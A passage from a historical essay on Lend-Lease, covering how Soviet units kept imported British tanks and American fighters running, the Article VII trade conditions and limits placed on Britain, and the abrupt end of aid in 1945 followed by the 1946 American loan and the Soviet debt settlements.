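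Later reports are more favourable, especially about the Valentine. A Red Army review from April 1943, in Tank Archives' *Lend Lease Review* (2021), concluded that units had used British tanks successfully. But repairs took three to four times as long because the tanks were complex, and coolant hoses along the floor could freeze even with the engine running. The review recommended using the tanks in the south, where they could operate all year.

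By November 1943, one brigade had used Valentine and Matilda tanks for over a year and a half. In its report, included in Tank Archives' *British Tanks in 1943* (2023), the brigade described the Valentine as reliable and easy to repair in the field when parts were available. When the parts kits fell short, mechanics took parts from wrecks. The Valentine's running gear bearings wore out after 400 to 500 km. The Matilda was much worse. Mud packed behind its side armour and stopped the wheels turning, and 15 to 20 km of driving in this state ruined them. A comparison of Soviet records by Tank Archives (2014) also found that the Matilda often broke down on marches and the Valentine rarely did.

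### Fighters without spare engines

In September 1941 the 126th Fighter Regiment became the first Soviet unit to train on the American Tomahawk, an early version of the P-40. Romanenko's *The P-40 in Soviet Aviation*, which draws on Soviet archives, describes how pilots and mechanics translated the English manuals with a dictionary in the evenings. Within a month the regiment took twenty aircraft to help defend Moscow.

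That winter, oil, hydraulic fluid and antifreeze froze as temperatures fell to −38°C. Radiators burst 38 times, and the regiment confiscated silver forks from nearby villages to use as solder. Mechanics replaced generators and cracked tyres with Soviet ones, and fitted taps to drain the fluids overnight. But nobody had sent spare engines, and even cartridges ran out. By mid-January 1942 only nine of the aircraft could fly.

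Other units were short of engines too. By May 1942 almost all the fighters of the 154th Regiment, near Leningrad, had reached the end of their engines' working lives. A repair base fitted Soviet engines to more than forty P-40s that otherwise could not have flown. This cut their top speed only from 477 to 465 km/h. A naval regiment in the Arctic left its P-40s parked without engines.

| Soviet unit or depot | Equipment | Date | Usable |
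|---|---|---|---|
| Gorky depot | British tanks | Early deliveries | 79 of 137 had escaped frost damage |
| 126th Fighter Regiment | Tomahawks | Mid-January 1942 | 9 of the original 20 |
| 2nd Guards Mixed Regiment (navy) | P-40Es | 1 November 1942 | 4 of 17 |
| The same regiment | P-40Es | 1 May 1943 | 1 of 9 had an engine |

Officers were more likely to record serious breakdowns, so these figures are not a fair sample of all imported equipment. The naval regiment had also received better fighters by then and had less reason to repair its P-40s.

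How units used the aircraft also mattered. The 19th Guards Regiment lost only one of its 30 P-40s in an accident, while the neighbouring 20th Guards, which had more P-40s, lost 14. In another regiment, pilots ran their engines at emergency power too often. Soviet engines roared at full power, but the American Allison sounded almost the same, so pilots did not realise how hard they were running it. Within a month the aircraft could no longer exceed 350 to 400 km/h.

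### The slower introduction of the Airacobra

The Soviet air force took more care with the American Bell P-39 Airacobra. The Royal Air Force had rejected the aircraft in December 1941, partly because of production defects, and sent many of its own to the Soviet Union. The first twenty reached a training regiment at Ivanovo, north-east of Moscow, around the New Year. A team from the air force's research institute assembled them, according to Romanenko's *Early Versions of Airacobra Aircraft in Soviet Aviation. Part 1*.

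None of the specialists knew English. Their leader and a British engineer who was there to help with Hurricane fighters both spoke French, so they worked through the technical questions in that language. The team added oil taps and a device that blew hot air into the engine before starting. After flight tests in April, the team wrote a short handbook in Russian. Regiments began to fly the Airacobra in combat in May, more than four months after the first deliveries.

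The first two regiments to retrain at Ivanovo took 26 and 27 days. In its first three months at the front, one of them claimed 64 enemy aircraft and lost eight of its own. Soviet claims may be too high, but such low losses suggest that the pilots could handle the Airacobra well. They also fought mostly below 5,000 metres, where it performed best.

Some faults appeared only in regular use. Engines failed on Soviet oil until mechanics began to filter it. Connecting rods broke loose and smashed through the engine casing, so testers worked out safer engine settings to make this less common. According to Aviation of World War II, the air defence force alone had the tails of 326 Airacobras strengthened. The nose wheel often broke on rough airfields, so pilots had to taxi slowly.

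Harrison argues that imported weapons added little to Soviet fighting power, because British tanks were not rugged enough and Western aircraft were too sophisticated for poorly trained operators. The early tank reports partly support him. The Airacobra is a strong counterexample, though the air force first gave it to experienced regiments and spent months preparing it. Such a delay would have made little sense for the tanks sent to defend Moscow.

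### When the model changed

New models also made maintenance harder, because a unit with several types needed parts and trained mechanics for each. In the spring of 1943, two Soviet fighter regiments on the Black Sea had seven aircraft types between them, with only three to eleven of each.

The air force limited this mixture by re-equipping whole regiments and passing older aircraft to air defence or the navy. By January 1945 the air defence force had 409 P-40s, while front-line air armies had almost none. For tanks, the Soviet government preferred to keep receiving one familiar model, the Valentine. Canada built its Valentines almost entirely for the Soviet Union.

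American trucks needed less adaptation. The Studebaker US6, which the Soviet Union received in the largest numbers, had a simple engine that could run on low-octane petrol. The Red Army tested eleven of them between July 1942 and May 1943, then raised the permitted load from 2.5 to 4 short tons. Studebaker had begun to fit open cabs, as the US Army wanted, but went back to closed ones after about 10,000 trucks because of the climate in the Soviet Union, its main customer for the truck.

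### Fuel, additives and tyres

High-performance aircraft engines needed high-octane petrol, which resists burning too early under pressure. The Soviet Union had plenty of oil but could not refine enough of this fuel, so it imported both finished aviation petrol and additives to improve its own. Robert Jones, a historian whom Harrison quotes, noted that many Soviet aircraft and American trucks ran on petrol improved in this way.

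A small tonnage of additives could therefore improve a much larger quantity of Soviet fuel. Harrison, citing a Soviet planning report, gives Lend-Lease aviation fuel in 1944 as 37 per cent of Soviet output. If that is the right basis, imports made up 27 per cent of the combined supply (37 ÷ 137). However, the same table gives 100 per cent for natural rubber, which would make more sense as a share of total supply, so the aviation fuel figure may also be a share of total supply.

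Harrison's figures for army spending show that imports' share of the army's fuel, by value, rose from almost nothing in 1942 to 13 per cent in 1943 and 25 per cent in 1944.

Tyres depended on imported rubber, much of it from the British Empire, because the Soviet Union had very little of its own. Soviet factories could make some replacements, as the 126th Regiment found, but several hundred thousand imported trucks greatly increased demand. The American tyre plant sent under Lend-Lease was meant to increase Soviet production.

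Harrison calls aid of this kind a "complementary package". Imported trucks were much more useful with suitable fuel, radios to direct the units they carried, and rations that soldiers could take with them. Without these, some of the trucks' capacity would have gone unused.

### An illustration of the value of spares

This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly a fleet shrinks without parts. Suppose an army receives 100 machines, a fifth of those running break down each month, a repair takes a month, and none are lost in battle. That breakdown rate is close to that of the 126th Regiment, whose flyable Tomahawks fell from 20 to 9 in about three months.

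Suppose a fleet starts with 100 machines, and a fifth of those still running break down each month. Without any repairs, 100 × 0.8ⁿ machines are still running after *n* months. If mechanics strip half the broken machines to repair the other half, the fleet shrinks more slowly. With a steady flow of spares, they can repair every machine.

| Machines running after | No repairs | Parts from broken machines | Steady flow of spares |
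|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 months | 51 | 67 | 83 |
| 6 months | 26 | 51 | 83 |

Without spares, the supplier would have to send about 17 new machines every month to keep 83 running. Deliveries would look more impressive, but the army would be no stronger, and the new machines would usually take far more factory time and shipping space than the spare parts.

### Machinery left to rust

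Harrison argues that imported machines rusted in Soviet railway yards because the Soviet Union lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to install, staff and supply what arrived. Western observers blamed neglect.

His argument starts from the shortage of labour. Importing a lathe freed the Soviet workers who would have built one, but the economy could move them to other jobs only gradually. In the short run, the country could therefore import too many machines. If a factory had no space for a lathe or nobody to operate it, the lathe produced nothing. Putting up a new building would have taken workers and materials from more urgent tasks, so it could be rational to let the lathe rust.

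To show negligence, critics would need evidence that machines lay idle even though buildings and workers were available. At least one factory put its imported machines to use quickly. Aviation Factory No. 150 received forty imported machine tools in July 1942, and HistoryNet calls them the critical factor in bringing it up to planned capacity within two months. Soviet mechanics' efforts to save tanks and aircraft also make general indifference to imported equipment unlikely.

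Harrison's explanation is plausible, but he does not count the rusting machines or trace them to particular factories. It also accounts for idle machines better than for rusted ones. Greasing a machine and covering it with a tarpaulin would have taken little labour, so carelessness probably caused some of the waste.

The Soviet government had chosen much of this machinery itself, sometimes before it had a place to install it. Ordering early was still sensible, because industrial machinery could take years to arrive and nobody knew in 1941 which factories would be ready.

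## The conditions attached: Article VII and British trade

Under Article VII of the master agreement of February 1942, Britain made the United States a promise about its future trade policy instead of paying money. Britain also accepted limits on its wartime exports, and the United States pressed it to keep its gold and dollar reserves low. Article VII caused the most argument, but the other two conditions had more effect during the war.

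### What Article VII said

The Lend-Lease Act let Roosevelt decide what the United States should get in return for its aid. In the summer of 1941, American officials considered asking for rubber, tin or new ships in exchange for food and other non-military supplies. Sayers (1956) explains in *Financial Policy 1939-45* that they dropped the idea partly because such payments would have weakened British trade after the war. Roosevelt then gave the negotiations to the State Department, whose head, Cordell Hull, had campaigned for years for freer trade.

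The text is in HMSO's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom and the United States* (1942). Article VI promised to count British reciprocal aid in the final settlement. Article VII said that the settlement must not "burden commerce between the two countries", which in practice ruled out war debts like those of the 1920s. The settlement also had to provide for joint action, open to other countries, to expand production, employment and trade. This action was to aim at two further things:

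- "the elimination of all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce";
- "the reduction of tariffs and other trade barriers".

The two governments were to begin talks on this "at an early convenient date". The article set no deadline and named no particular tariff.

The difference between "elimination" and "reduction" mattered because of imperial preference, under which Britain, the Dominions and the colonies charged lower tariffs on each other's goods than on foreign ones. They had greatly extended the system at a conference in Ottawa in 1932. Imperial preference was a form of discrimination, so Article VII called for its elimination. American tariffs were high but mostly treated all foreign countries alike, so they only had to be reduced. On a literal reading, a country could cut its tariff slightly and still charge everyone 40 per cent, but it could not charge 10 per cent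 and exempt the Dominions.

### From Keynes's first reaction to Roosevelt's assurance

On 28 July 1941 Dean Acheson, an Assistant Secretary of State, gave the first draft of Article VII to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who was negotiating for the British Treasury. The draft barred each country from discriminating against the other's goods. Keynes asked whether this would rule out imperial preference, and Acheson thought it would. Acheson added that some people might read it as a ban on import and exchange controls, which British officials expected to need after the war because Britain would be short of dollars.

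Keynes told London that it was "of enormous importance" to settle that there would be no war debts. But he found the clause on discrimination awkward. He thought it was the State Department's "pet idea" and that Roosevelt had nothing so definite in mind.

In *Mr R G Casey Minister to the United States*, Casey reported to the Australian government that Keynes's remarks in Washington had made the Americans fear that Britain would go back to bargaining with one country at a time. They admitted to Casey that they wanted to remove imperial preference, but called this an objective and "not a specific undertaking".

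In August Roosevelt tried to put the words "without discrimination" into the Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims he and Churchill were drafting. Churchill said he would have to consult the Dominions, and Roosevelt let the matter drop, but the State Department kept pressing the point. In the autumn the British offered a new draft of Article VII that promised only to avoid "harmful discriminations". *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Assistant Secretary of State (Acheson)* records the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, explaining that the British Treasury feared making promises Britain might be unable to keep, and that the government feared trouble in the Conservative Party. The final text, like the British draft, took account of "governing economic conditions", but it left out the word "harmful".

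After Pearl Harbor, some British officials argued privately that allies should owe each other nothing further. But Britain had already accepted aid under an Act that required something in return, and Roosevelt's administration still wanted an agreement to show Congress.

The War Cabinet was still divided in early February 1942. Winant reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State* that the Chancellor led the opposition and that the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, was the only minister who really fought for the American position. Keynes and other economists had by then come round to it. Ministers assumed that Article VII was Hull's project and that Roosevelt cared little about it, so Winant suggested that Roosevelt tell Halifax otherwise. On 11 February Australia's Commonwealth Government (1942) urged London not to let the article delay an agreement.

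Roosevelt then sent Churchill a personal assurance that Article VII contained no commitment to abolish imperial preference, and said he realised the British government could not give one "now if it wanted to". But he wanted nothing excluded from the later talks, according to a summary by the Churchill Archives Centre (1942). The War Cabinet accepted this, and Britain signed on 23 February. The next day Attlee told Parliament that neither side had made any commitment on tariffs or preferences in advance of the talks. Churchill did not make Roosevelt's assurance public until December 1945.

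### The limit on exports

American exporters began complaining about British competition before the first Lend-Lease goods reached Britain. They objected especially to sales of British machinery and tinplate in South America, and asked why their rivals should have materials they themselves could not get. But Britain needed some exports to pay for food from countries such as Argentina. According to *Lend-Lease*, a chapter of the British official war history, the volume of British exports was already about half its 1935 level when the Lend-Lease Act passed.

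Roosevelt's administration wanted to settle the dispute before it asked Congress for more money. In one draft, the Americans told Britain to concentrate on "traditional articles, such as Scotch Whisky, fine textiles". An earlier version had specified Harris tweeds. The economist Dennis Robertson complained that such wording made Britain sound like a picturesque little country that had only recently taken up real industry.

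The British government gave a less insulting undertaking on 10 September 1941. It had three main parts:

- Britain would not use Lend-Lease materials in exports. Where it could not keep them separate, it had to use at least as much of the material at home as it received under Lend-Lease.
- It would not use similar materials to enter new markets or expand its trade at the expense of American exporters.
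- It would not export goods containing American materials that were scarce in the United States, even if it had paid for them. There were a few exceptions, such as spare parts for British machines already abroad.

The first rule was quite generous. If Britain received one million tons of steel under Lend-Lease and used ten million at home, it could still export steel. The other two rules were much stricter. The undertaking was formally a unilateral statement of British policy, but the Lend-Lease Administration set up a staff to police it. The United States accepted no similar limits, even after Britain began to supply it with raw materials without payment in 1943.

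*Lend-Lease* gives figures for the disputed trade with Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which add up as follows.

| British exports to the three countries, 1941, £ thousand | Machinery | Iron and steel goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 603 | 582 | 1,185 |
| April to June | 398 | 697 | 1,095 |
| July to September | 554 | 519 | 1,073 |
| October to December | 362 | 320 | 682 |

Exports fell by 36 per cent in the first full quarter after the undertaking. Sayers points out that shortages of ships and factory capacity would have cut exports anyway, so the undertaking did not necessarily cause the fall. He is more certain that the undertaking damaged long-standing connections with customers, especially in South America. Britain would have to rebuild these connections after the war, when, according to Dobson, the government expected to need exports at 150 per cent of their 1938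 level.

From 1942 to 1944 the British tried repeatedly to replace the undertaking with a joint declaration. *Report by Sir Samuel Beale on Negotiations in Washington* included a draft that American officials had said they would accept, but the two governments never issued one. To get out of the undertaking, the British finally decided to pay for raw materials and manufactured goods that they had been getting under Lend-Lease. The payments began in January 1945 and removed most of the disputes. This freed exporters but used up dollars, and the Americans had also been trying to keep Britain's dollar reserves low.

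### The limit on reserves

British reserves had almost run out by April 1941. They recovered as Lend-Lease began to cover most of Britain's American bills and American troops spent their pay in Britain and the Empire. The table converts figures in pounds at $4.03 to the pound. Its figure for late 1942 comes from the Bank of England.

| Date | British gold and dollar reserves, $ million |
|---|---|
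| April 1941 | 12 |
| July 1941 | about 160 |
| Late autumn 1942 | nearly 800 |
| November 1943 | over 1,200 |
| Mid-1944 | 1,614 |

Many American officials thought that a country with dollars to spare should pay for more of its own supplies. In January 1943 Roosevelt approved a recommendation that British balances should stay between about $600 million and about $1 billion. The US Treasury's *Memorandum for the President* (1943) quotes the rule and puts the balances at more than $1,650 million by that December, well above the British figure. The Americans had not consulted the British, who heard of the rule almost by accident.

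The British objected that their debts were growing much faster than their reserves. India, Egypt and other countries were supplying British forces in return for pounds held in London, and after the war they might want to exchange those pounds for gold or dollars. *The Overseas Assets and Liabilities of the United Kingdom*, a British Treasury paper, argued that it was safer to borrow $3,200 million in a year and keep $800 million of it than to borrow $2,400 million and keep nothing. The net debt was the same, but in the first case Britain could pay a creditor who suddenly wanted dollars.

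Churchill gave Hopkins the British case in Cairo in December 1943, in papers published by the Office of the Historian as *Composite Memorandum Handed by Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant*. The papers put Britain's overseas debts at six or seven times its reserves and estimated that its net position was worsening by about $3 billion a year. They suggested letting the reserves grow by up to 30 per cent of any increase in the debts.

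Washington did not adopt this formula. It tried to hold the reserves down mainly by removing items from Lend-Lease, so that Britain had to buy them. It removed $48 million of tobacco for British civilians in 1943, and machine tools and other goods later. It also asked for raw materials as reciprocal aid, which cost Britain about $130 million a year in lost dollar sales. In February 1944 Roosevelt asked Churchill to consider reducing the reserves to about $1 billion. Churchill argued against it, and the reserves kept rising.

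The ceiling therefore never held. The tobacco and raw materials together cost Britain about $178 million a year, only 6 per cent of the annual worsening in its position. But two years of these payments would have equalled more than a fifth of Britain's mid-1944 reserve, which it was counting on to pay for imports after the war until its exports recovered.

### From Article VII to the General Agreement

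The talks promised in Article VII made slow progress, and three years after signing, Britain had given up no preferences under the article. British and American officials discussed trade and currency in Washington in the autumn of 1943 and met again in London early in 1945. In *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*, Churchill described these meetings as an informal attempt to find out where the two countries stood, without committing either government.

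In December 1945, when it negotiated its American loan, Britain accepted American trade proposals as the basis for an international conference. This led to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries concluded in Geneva in October 1947. Its main rule was that each member had to offer every other member the lowest tariff it charged any country on a given product. The agreement exempted existing preferences, including those of the British Commonwealth, but members could not create new ones or widen the old ones beyond their level on a set date. That date was 10 April 1947 for Britain and earlier for some other Commonwealth countries.

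Suppose Britain charged a 10 per cent tariff on a Canadian product and 20 per cent on the same product from the United States. It could keep this gap of 10 percentage points but not increase it. If it agreed to cut the tariff on the American product to 15 per cent and left the Canadian one unchanged, the gap would halve.

Negotiators in Geneva reduced many preferences and abolished some, but most survived. Inflation weakened others that were fixed in money terms, because a preference of one shilling on a ten-shilling article is worth 10 per cent, but only 5 per cent once the price has doubled. Britain began to dismantle what was left after it joined the European Economic Community in 1973. Article VII had called for eliminating all discrimination, but the United States got a ban on new preferences and a gradual decline in the old ones, and it cut many of its own tariffs in exchange.

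### Coercion or a mild bargain

Conservative supporters of the Empire, such as the minister Leopold Amery, saw Article VII as an attack on imperial unity. There is good evidence that the State Department wanted to use aid to break up a rival trading bloc. Acheson told Keynes that his draft would rule out imperial preference, and the department kept pressing after the two countries became allies. As late as September 1944, in a memorandum reproduced in the online document collection *America at war! (1941–)*, Hull proposed telling Churchill that Lend-Lease beyond Britain's strategic needs would depend partly on how soundly Britain set about restoring its economy.

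The terms were mild for the sums involved. The British Commonwealth received $30 billion of aid, and Article VII required a promise to negotiate. Many British officials also wanted freer trade, since Britain depended on exports. Halifax supported the American position, and Keynes eventually did too. But British economists disagreed about the timing, and some feared that moving quickly would make it harder for Britain to balance its payments after the war.

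The timing of Roosevelt's assurance also counts against the view that he used aid to destroy imperial preference. In February 1942 Britain was losing Singapore and could hardly have refused a firm American demand, yet Roosevelt said then that he was not asking for abolition. The State Department did want to end imperial preference, as its critics say, but Roosevelt would not use all the leverage that American aid gave him to achieve this.

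The export undertaking is better evidence of commercial self-interest. By 1942, according to Sayers, the Americans cared little about British exports to other regions but wanted to keep South American markets for themselves. American pressure to keep British reserves low is harder to interpret. American officials feared criticism in Congress and poorly understood Britain's debts to the rest of the Empire. Low reserves would make Britain more dependent on American help after the war, and so more likely to accept American views on trade, but this does not show that officials intended that result.

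### The same clause in the Soviet agreement

The same promises in the Soviet master agreement, reproduced in Seventeen Moments' *Lend-Lease Agreement*, had little effect. The Soviet government controlled all foreign trade and decided what to import, so cutting tariffs would have changed little. It had no system of preferences like Britain's, and it did not join the General Agreement.

The Americans also put much less pressure on the Soviet Union. In 1943 the US Treasury estimated Soviet gold and dollar reserves at $1,600 million, which was more than Britain had, with no significant debts against them. It did not ask the Soviet government to reduce them. When a British official asked why only Britain had to answer so many questions, the Americans admitted that the Soviet government would refuse to answer and would say that it meant to go on fighting with or without American help.

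Sayers thinks Britain was right to be more co-operative than the Soviet Union. The combined boards could not have shared out supplies without detailed information from both Britain and the United States. Britain also needed American support to keep other countries willing to hold pounds, which were paying for much of its war in India and the Middle East. The Soviet Union did not finance its war in this way, so it had less to lose by keeping its accounts secret.

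## When supply stopped: August 1945 and the loan of 1946

By the autumn of 1944 British officials knew that Lend-Lease would end with the war, but they expected plenty of warning. They planned to use the period between Germany's surrender and Japan's, which they called "Stage II", to move workers from arms factories into export industries while the United States kept supplying Britain. Stage II lasted only from 8 May to 14 August 1945.

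### An agreement that did not bind

Roosevelt and Churchill initialled the outline of a Stage II agreement at Quebec on 14 September 1944. They discussed $3.5 billion of munitions and $3 billion of other supplies for the first year. Keynes spent much of October and November in Washington working out the details with a committee under Morgenthau. *Ending of War Supply from N. America*, a chapter of *North American Supply*, gives totals that add up to $5.2 billion. American munitions supplies would fall to about 54 per cent of their 1944 level.

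The British had asked for a protocol like the Soviet one, but the American departments instead wrote letters accepting the figures to Morgenthau, who was to report informally to Roosevelt. There was no record that Roosevelt formally approved the figures. An American member of one of the combined boards later told Hall, the chapter's author, "You British can make agreements that will stick. We cannot". Other departments could refuse to honour an American official's promise, and Congress could refuse to pay for it.

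In April 1945 Congress renewed the Lend-Lease Act but banned its use for post-war relief, rehabilitation or reconstruction. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Hopkins was too ill to take up the British case. After Germany surrendered, American air officers insisted that the Stage II agreement did not bind their government. Britain had already cut its own aircraft production because of the agreement, and could no longer fully equip the air forces it meant to use against Japan. By the end of June it had received only about a fifth of the assignments it needed for that war.

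Churchill complained to Truman on 28 May that "the machine has come to a standstill", and waited seven weeks for an answer. Truman then promised to follow the schedules in general, but at the end of July he limited military aid to forces taking part in the war against Japan. British officials estimated that supplying the country's occupation forces in Europe would now cost Britain $300 to $400 million.

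Neither government expected the war to end soon. In March the War Department had assumed that Stage II would last until 31 December 1946. The State Department's *Lend-Lease During the Second Year of Phase II*, a briefing paper for the Potsdam conference in July, advised Truman what to say if Churchill asked for another year of aid.

### The halt in Soviet shipments

The Americans had already stopped supplies to the Soviet Union with almost no notice. On 11 May Crowley and the Acting Secretary of State, Joseph Grew, gave Truman a memorandum on Soviet aid. Minkova reproduces the text in *Lend-Lease in early post-war Soviet-American relations*. Supplies for a Soviet campaign against Japan and equipment for factories that the Americans had already partly delivered would continue. Everything else "should be cut off immediately as far as physically practicable". Truman later wrote that he had signed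 the memorandum without reading it.

The next day a shipping committee argued over that phrase, and officials from Crowley's agency won with a strict reading. Ports stopped loading ships for the Soviet Union and other allies, and ships already at sea received orders to turn back. Soviet trade officials at the docks found out before their embassy received the official note. They protested, and the Americans reversed the orders to the ships the same day. According to the Evening Post's *Lend-Lease for Russia* (1945), Truman said on 23 May that supplies would continue until the current protocol ended on 30 June. Hopkins went to Moscow and apologised to Stalin for a "technical misunderstanding by one government agency".

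Supplies to the Soviet Union did not return to their old level. The Soviet government asked for 570,000 tons for the Far East. The War Department approved 185,000 tons and had about half of that ready to ship before Japan surrendered. The Soviet trade minister, Anastas Mikoyan, was also worried about $330 million of undelivered industrial orders. Harriman (1945) reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* that Mikoyan had heard the Americans were diverting this equipment to France, Belgium and others.

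Many Russian historians have described the halt as a surprise move against the Soviet Union. Minkova disagrees because the order also stopped ships bound for other allies, and because Harriman had told Soviet ministers in 1943 and 1944 that Lend-Lease would end with the fighting. Mikoyan admitted in June 1945 that he had known this but had not expected it to happen so suddenly. Soviet leaders did have some reason to suspect political pressure, because Harriman had been urging Truman to take a firmer line with Moscow.

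### The decision of August 1945

On 30 June Congress approved more than $3 billion of non-military supplies for Britain for the coming year. During the hearings, officials promised that Lend-Lease would stop when Japan surrendered or very soon afterwards, perhaps within thirty days. They assumed the surrender was at least six months away, but it came six weeks after the vote.

Some American officials wanted to end Lend-Lease more gradually. A telegram of 16 August, published by the State Department (1945), recommended accepting British requests for a few more weeks, delivering everything by the end of the year and settling the bill later. Two days later Winant forwarded a message from Will Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State, who called Britain's position "undoubtedly very serious". The early victory had left British industry much less ready for peace than planned. On 21 August Truman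 announced that he had ordered an immediate end to Lend-Lease. The British Supply Council heard the news from a messenger during a meeting.

In July, Truman had written to Churchill that he would "abide strictly by the law" (*President Truman to Prime Minister Churchill*). As Vice-President he had helped to get the Act renewed, and he felt personally responsible to Congress for keeping within its limits. The Act gave him some freedom to decide when the war had legally ended, though his officials later said that the law had left him no choice. On 5 September he allowed aid to continue to any allied forces still fighting Japanese resistance.

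Hall thinks Congress and public opinion explain the hasty end of Lend-Lease in August 1945 better than the law does. American industry was quickly returning to civilian production, and the government was cancelling war contracts. In a poll that June, most Americans seemed to want Britain to repay Lend-Lease in full, even for weapons its forces had used up in battle.

The day before the announcement, British ministers had told the public about new cuts in food and clothing rations. Attlee, now Prime Minister, regretted that Washington had acted without consulting Britain. Churchill called the way Washington had acted "rough and harsh", though he repeated his praise for Lend-Lease. In *Finance and Investment*, published in the *Spectator*, Custos (1945) doubted that Roosevelt would have let it happen.

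Supplies slowed but did not stop. The United States kept paying for ocean freight for sixty days, Britain continued to supply American forces, and the two governments agreed to work out the bill later.

### Keynes's estimate of the gap

In August 1945 Britain was spending about £2,000 million a year abroad and earning about £800 million. The gap was £1,200 million, or roughly $4.8 billion, and British reserves of £453 million would have covered it for four and a half months. The gap would narrow as troops came home and exports recovered, but exports were at less than a third of their pre-war volume. In mid-1945 only 400,000 people worked directly in export industries, while 9.2 million were in the armed forces, civil defence or war industries.

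The day before Japan surrendered, Keynes told ministers in *Our Overseas Financial Prospects* (1945) that Britain needed about $5 billion from the United States to cover the whole transition to peace, even if exports grew quickly and the government cut its overseas spending. The Treasury expected the transition to take three to five years.

Keynes considered several ways this might turn out:

- The United States might give the money, or call it a credit without really expecting repayment. Britain could accept either.
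- It might insist on interest and fixed repayments. Keynes wanted to resist this, because he was not confident that Britain could pay.
- It might give too little help, or none. Britain would then suffer what he called "a financial Dunkirk". It would have to withdraw suddenly from its commitments abroad, impose more austerity than during the war and postpone the new Labour government's plans. He thought it would take about five years to get over most of the difficulties.

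He did not really expect the third outcome. In practice, he wrote, "we shall in the end accept the best terms we can get".

### The settlement and the loan

Keynes went to Washington in September hoping for a grant or an interest-free loan. *What's the Context* (2020), by British government historians, explains that the British saw such terms as "justice" for their wartime sacrifices and a loan with interest as "temptation". The Chancellor suggested asking the Americans for a grant based on what Britain had paid them before Lend-Lease, but this proposal, which Keynes called "pensioning the past", failed. Some ministers wanted to hold out for better terms. The Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, persuaded the Cabinet to accept a loan, above all to keep Britain close to the United States.

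The two governments signed the agreements on 6 December 1945. Britain owed nothing for goods it had used up or lost in the war. It had to return the ships but could keep its Lend-Lease weapons, although the United States reserved the right to ask for them back. For everything else it agreed to pay $650 million, about 2.4 per cent of the $27 billion of Lend-Lease aid to the United Kingdom. The sum consisted of $472 million for civilian goods still in stock, $60 million for American property in Britain and $118 million for supplies since Japan's surrender, after deducting what Britain had supplied in return.

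This was more than the British thought the goods were worth and less than the Americans had wanted. Keynes considered it very generous. Britain had made a similar bargain in January, when it bought 58,000 Lend-Lease machine tools for $31.5 million, 19 per cent of their original value.

The State Department published the text of the loan agreement that month. Britain could borrow up to $3,750 million until the end of 1951, and would then repay it in fifty equal yearly instalments at 2 per cent interest. The same terms applied to the $650 million. For a debt *P* at interest rate *r*, the yearly payment is *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵⁰). At 2 per cent this comes to $31.823 million for every $1,000 million borrowed, which is the figure in the agreement.

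| | Debt, $ million | Yearly payment, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, if Britain drew all of it | 3,750 | 119.3 |
| Settlement of Lend-Lease and other claims | 650 | 20.7 |
| Total | 4,400 | 140.0 |

The first year's payment would comprise $88 million in interest and $52 million in principal. Because Britain paid no interest before 1951, the true rate over the life of the loan was about 1.6 per cent. Britain could ask the United States to waive a year's interest if British reserves were weak and Britain's average overseas earnings over five years fell below the cost of its pre-war imports, adjusted for prices.

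### Five weeks of convertibility

In return for the loan, Britain promised to make sterling convertible within a year of the agreement taking effect. A country that earned pounds from current trade could then exchange them for dollars to spend in the United States. The pounds that countries had built up in London during the war were to be settled separately. Truman signed the loan into law on 15 July 1946, so the deadline was 15 July 1947.

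Britain met the deadline, but it had already drawn more than half of the loan. American prices had risen sharply, so the dollars bought less than the negotiators had expected, and a fuel crisis that winter had cut British exports. Many other countries were also short of dollars, and once they could exchange their pounds for dollars, Britain was in effect paying for some of their American imports as well as its own. It suspended convertibility on 20 August, when only about $400 million of the loan remained.

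Convertibility made the crisis much worse, but Britain was already using up the loan quickly before convertibility began. Even without convertibility, the money would probably have run out in 1948, three years before the agreement required Britain to start repaying. Marshall Plan aid began in 1948.

Repayment was easier than Keynes had feared. When Britain devalued the pound in 1949, the yearly payment rose from about £35 million to £50 million, but later inflation made this a small sum. The fifty payments began in 1951 and were due to end in 2000, but Britain postponed six and made the last in December 2006.

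### Soviet loan requests and the 1972 settlement

According to Harrison, the Soviet Union also asked for loans of $1 billion in February 1944, $6 billion in January 1945 and $1 billion again on 28 August 1945. It never received an answer to the last request, which American officials said they had lost while transferring files between agencies.

Separate talks about buying industrial equipment on credit had also failed. According to Minkova, the Americans wanted 2 to 3 per cent interest, with repayments starting after five years, while the Soviet side offered 0.5 per cent, with repayments starting in the sixteenth year. Harrison thinks Soviet officials demanded too much because they expected a slump in the United States after the war. In October 1945 the Soviet Union accepted a thirty-year credit of $240 million at 2⅜ per cent, but only for goods it had already ordered and not yet received.

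The United States also wanted payment for the civilian goods left over after the war. The State Department's *Memorandum Concerning Estimated Inventory of Lend-Lease Articles* (1947) says the department had been asking for a list of them since the late summer of 1945. The Americans valued the goods at $2.6 billion and asked for $1.3 billion. By the time the two governments were ready to settle, the American figure was much lower. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, refers to $751 million plus $200 million in interest.

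The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) describes the settlement that followed on 18 October 1972, together with a trade agreement. The Soviet Union was to pay $722 million by 2001, but most of this depended on the United States applying its normal tariffs to Soviet goods. Congress would not allow this unless the Soviet Union permitted freer emigration, and the Soviet government stopped after paying $48 million. The White House's *Russia Trade Relations Agreement And Annexes Concerning Settlement Of Lend-Lease Accounts* (1992) covers the remaining debt twenty years later.

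### What a slower ending would have changed

Britain would have faced most of its payments problem however Lend-Lease ended, because it had spent six years running up debts and giving up exports. Under the Stage II agreement, non-military supplies were worth about $216 million a month. If they had continued until the end of 1945, as the telegram of 16 August proposed, Britain would have received just under $1 billion more, about a fifth of what Keynes thought it needed. It might have had to pay for some of these supplies later.

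A longer war against Japan would have given Britain more time to rebuild its exports. But its overseas debts would have kept growing, and the Americans had assigned it very few weapons since May.

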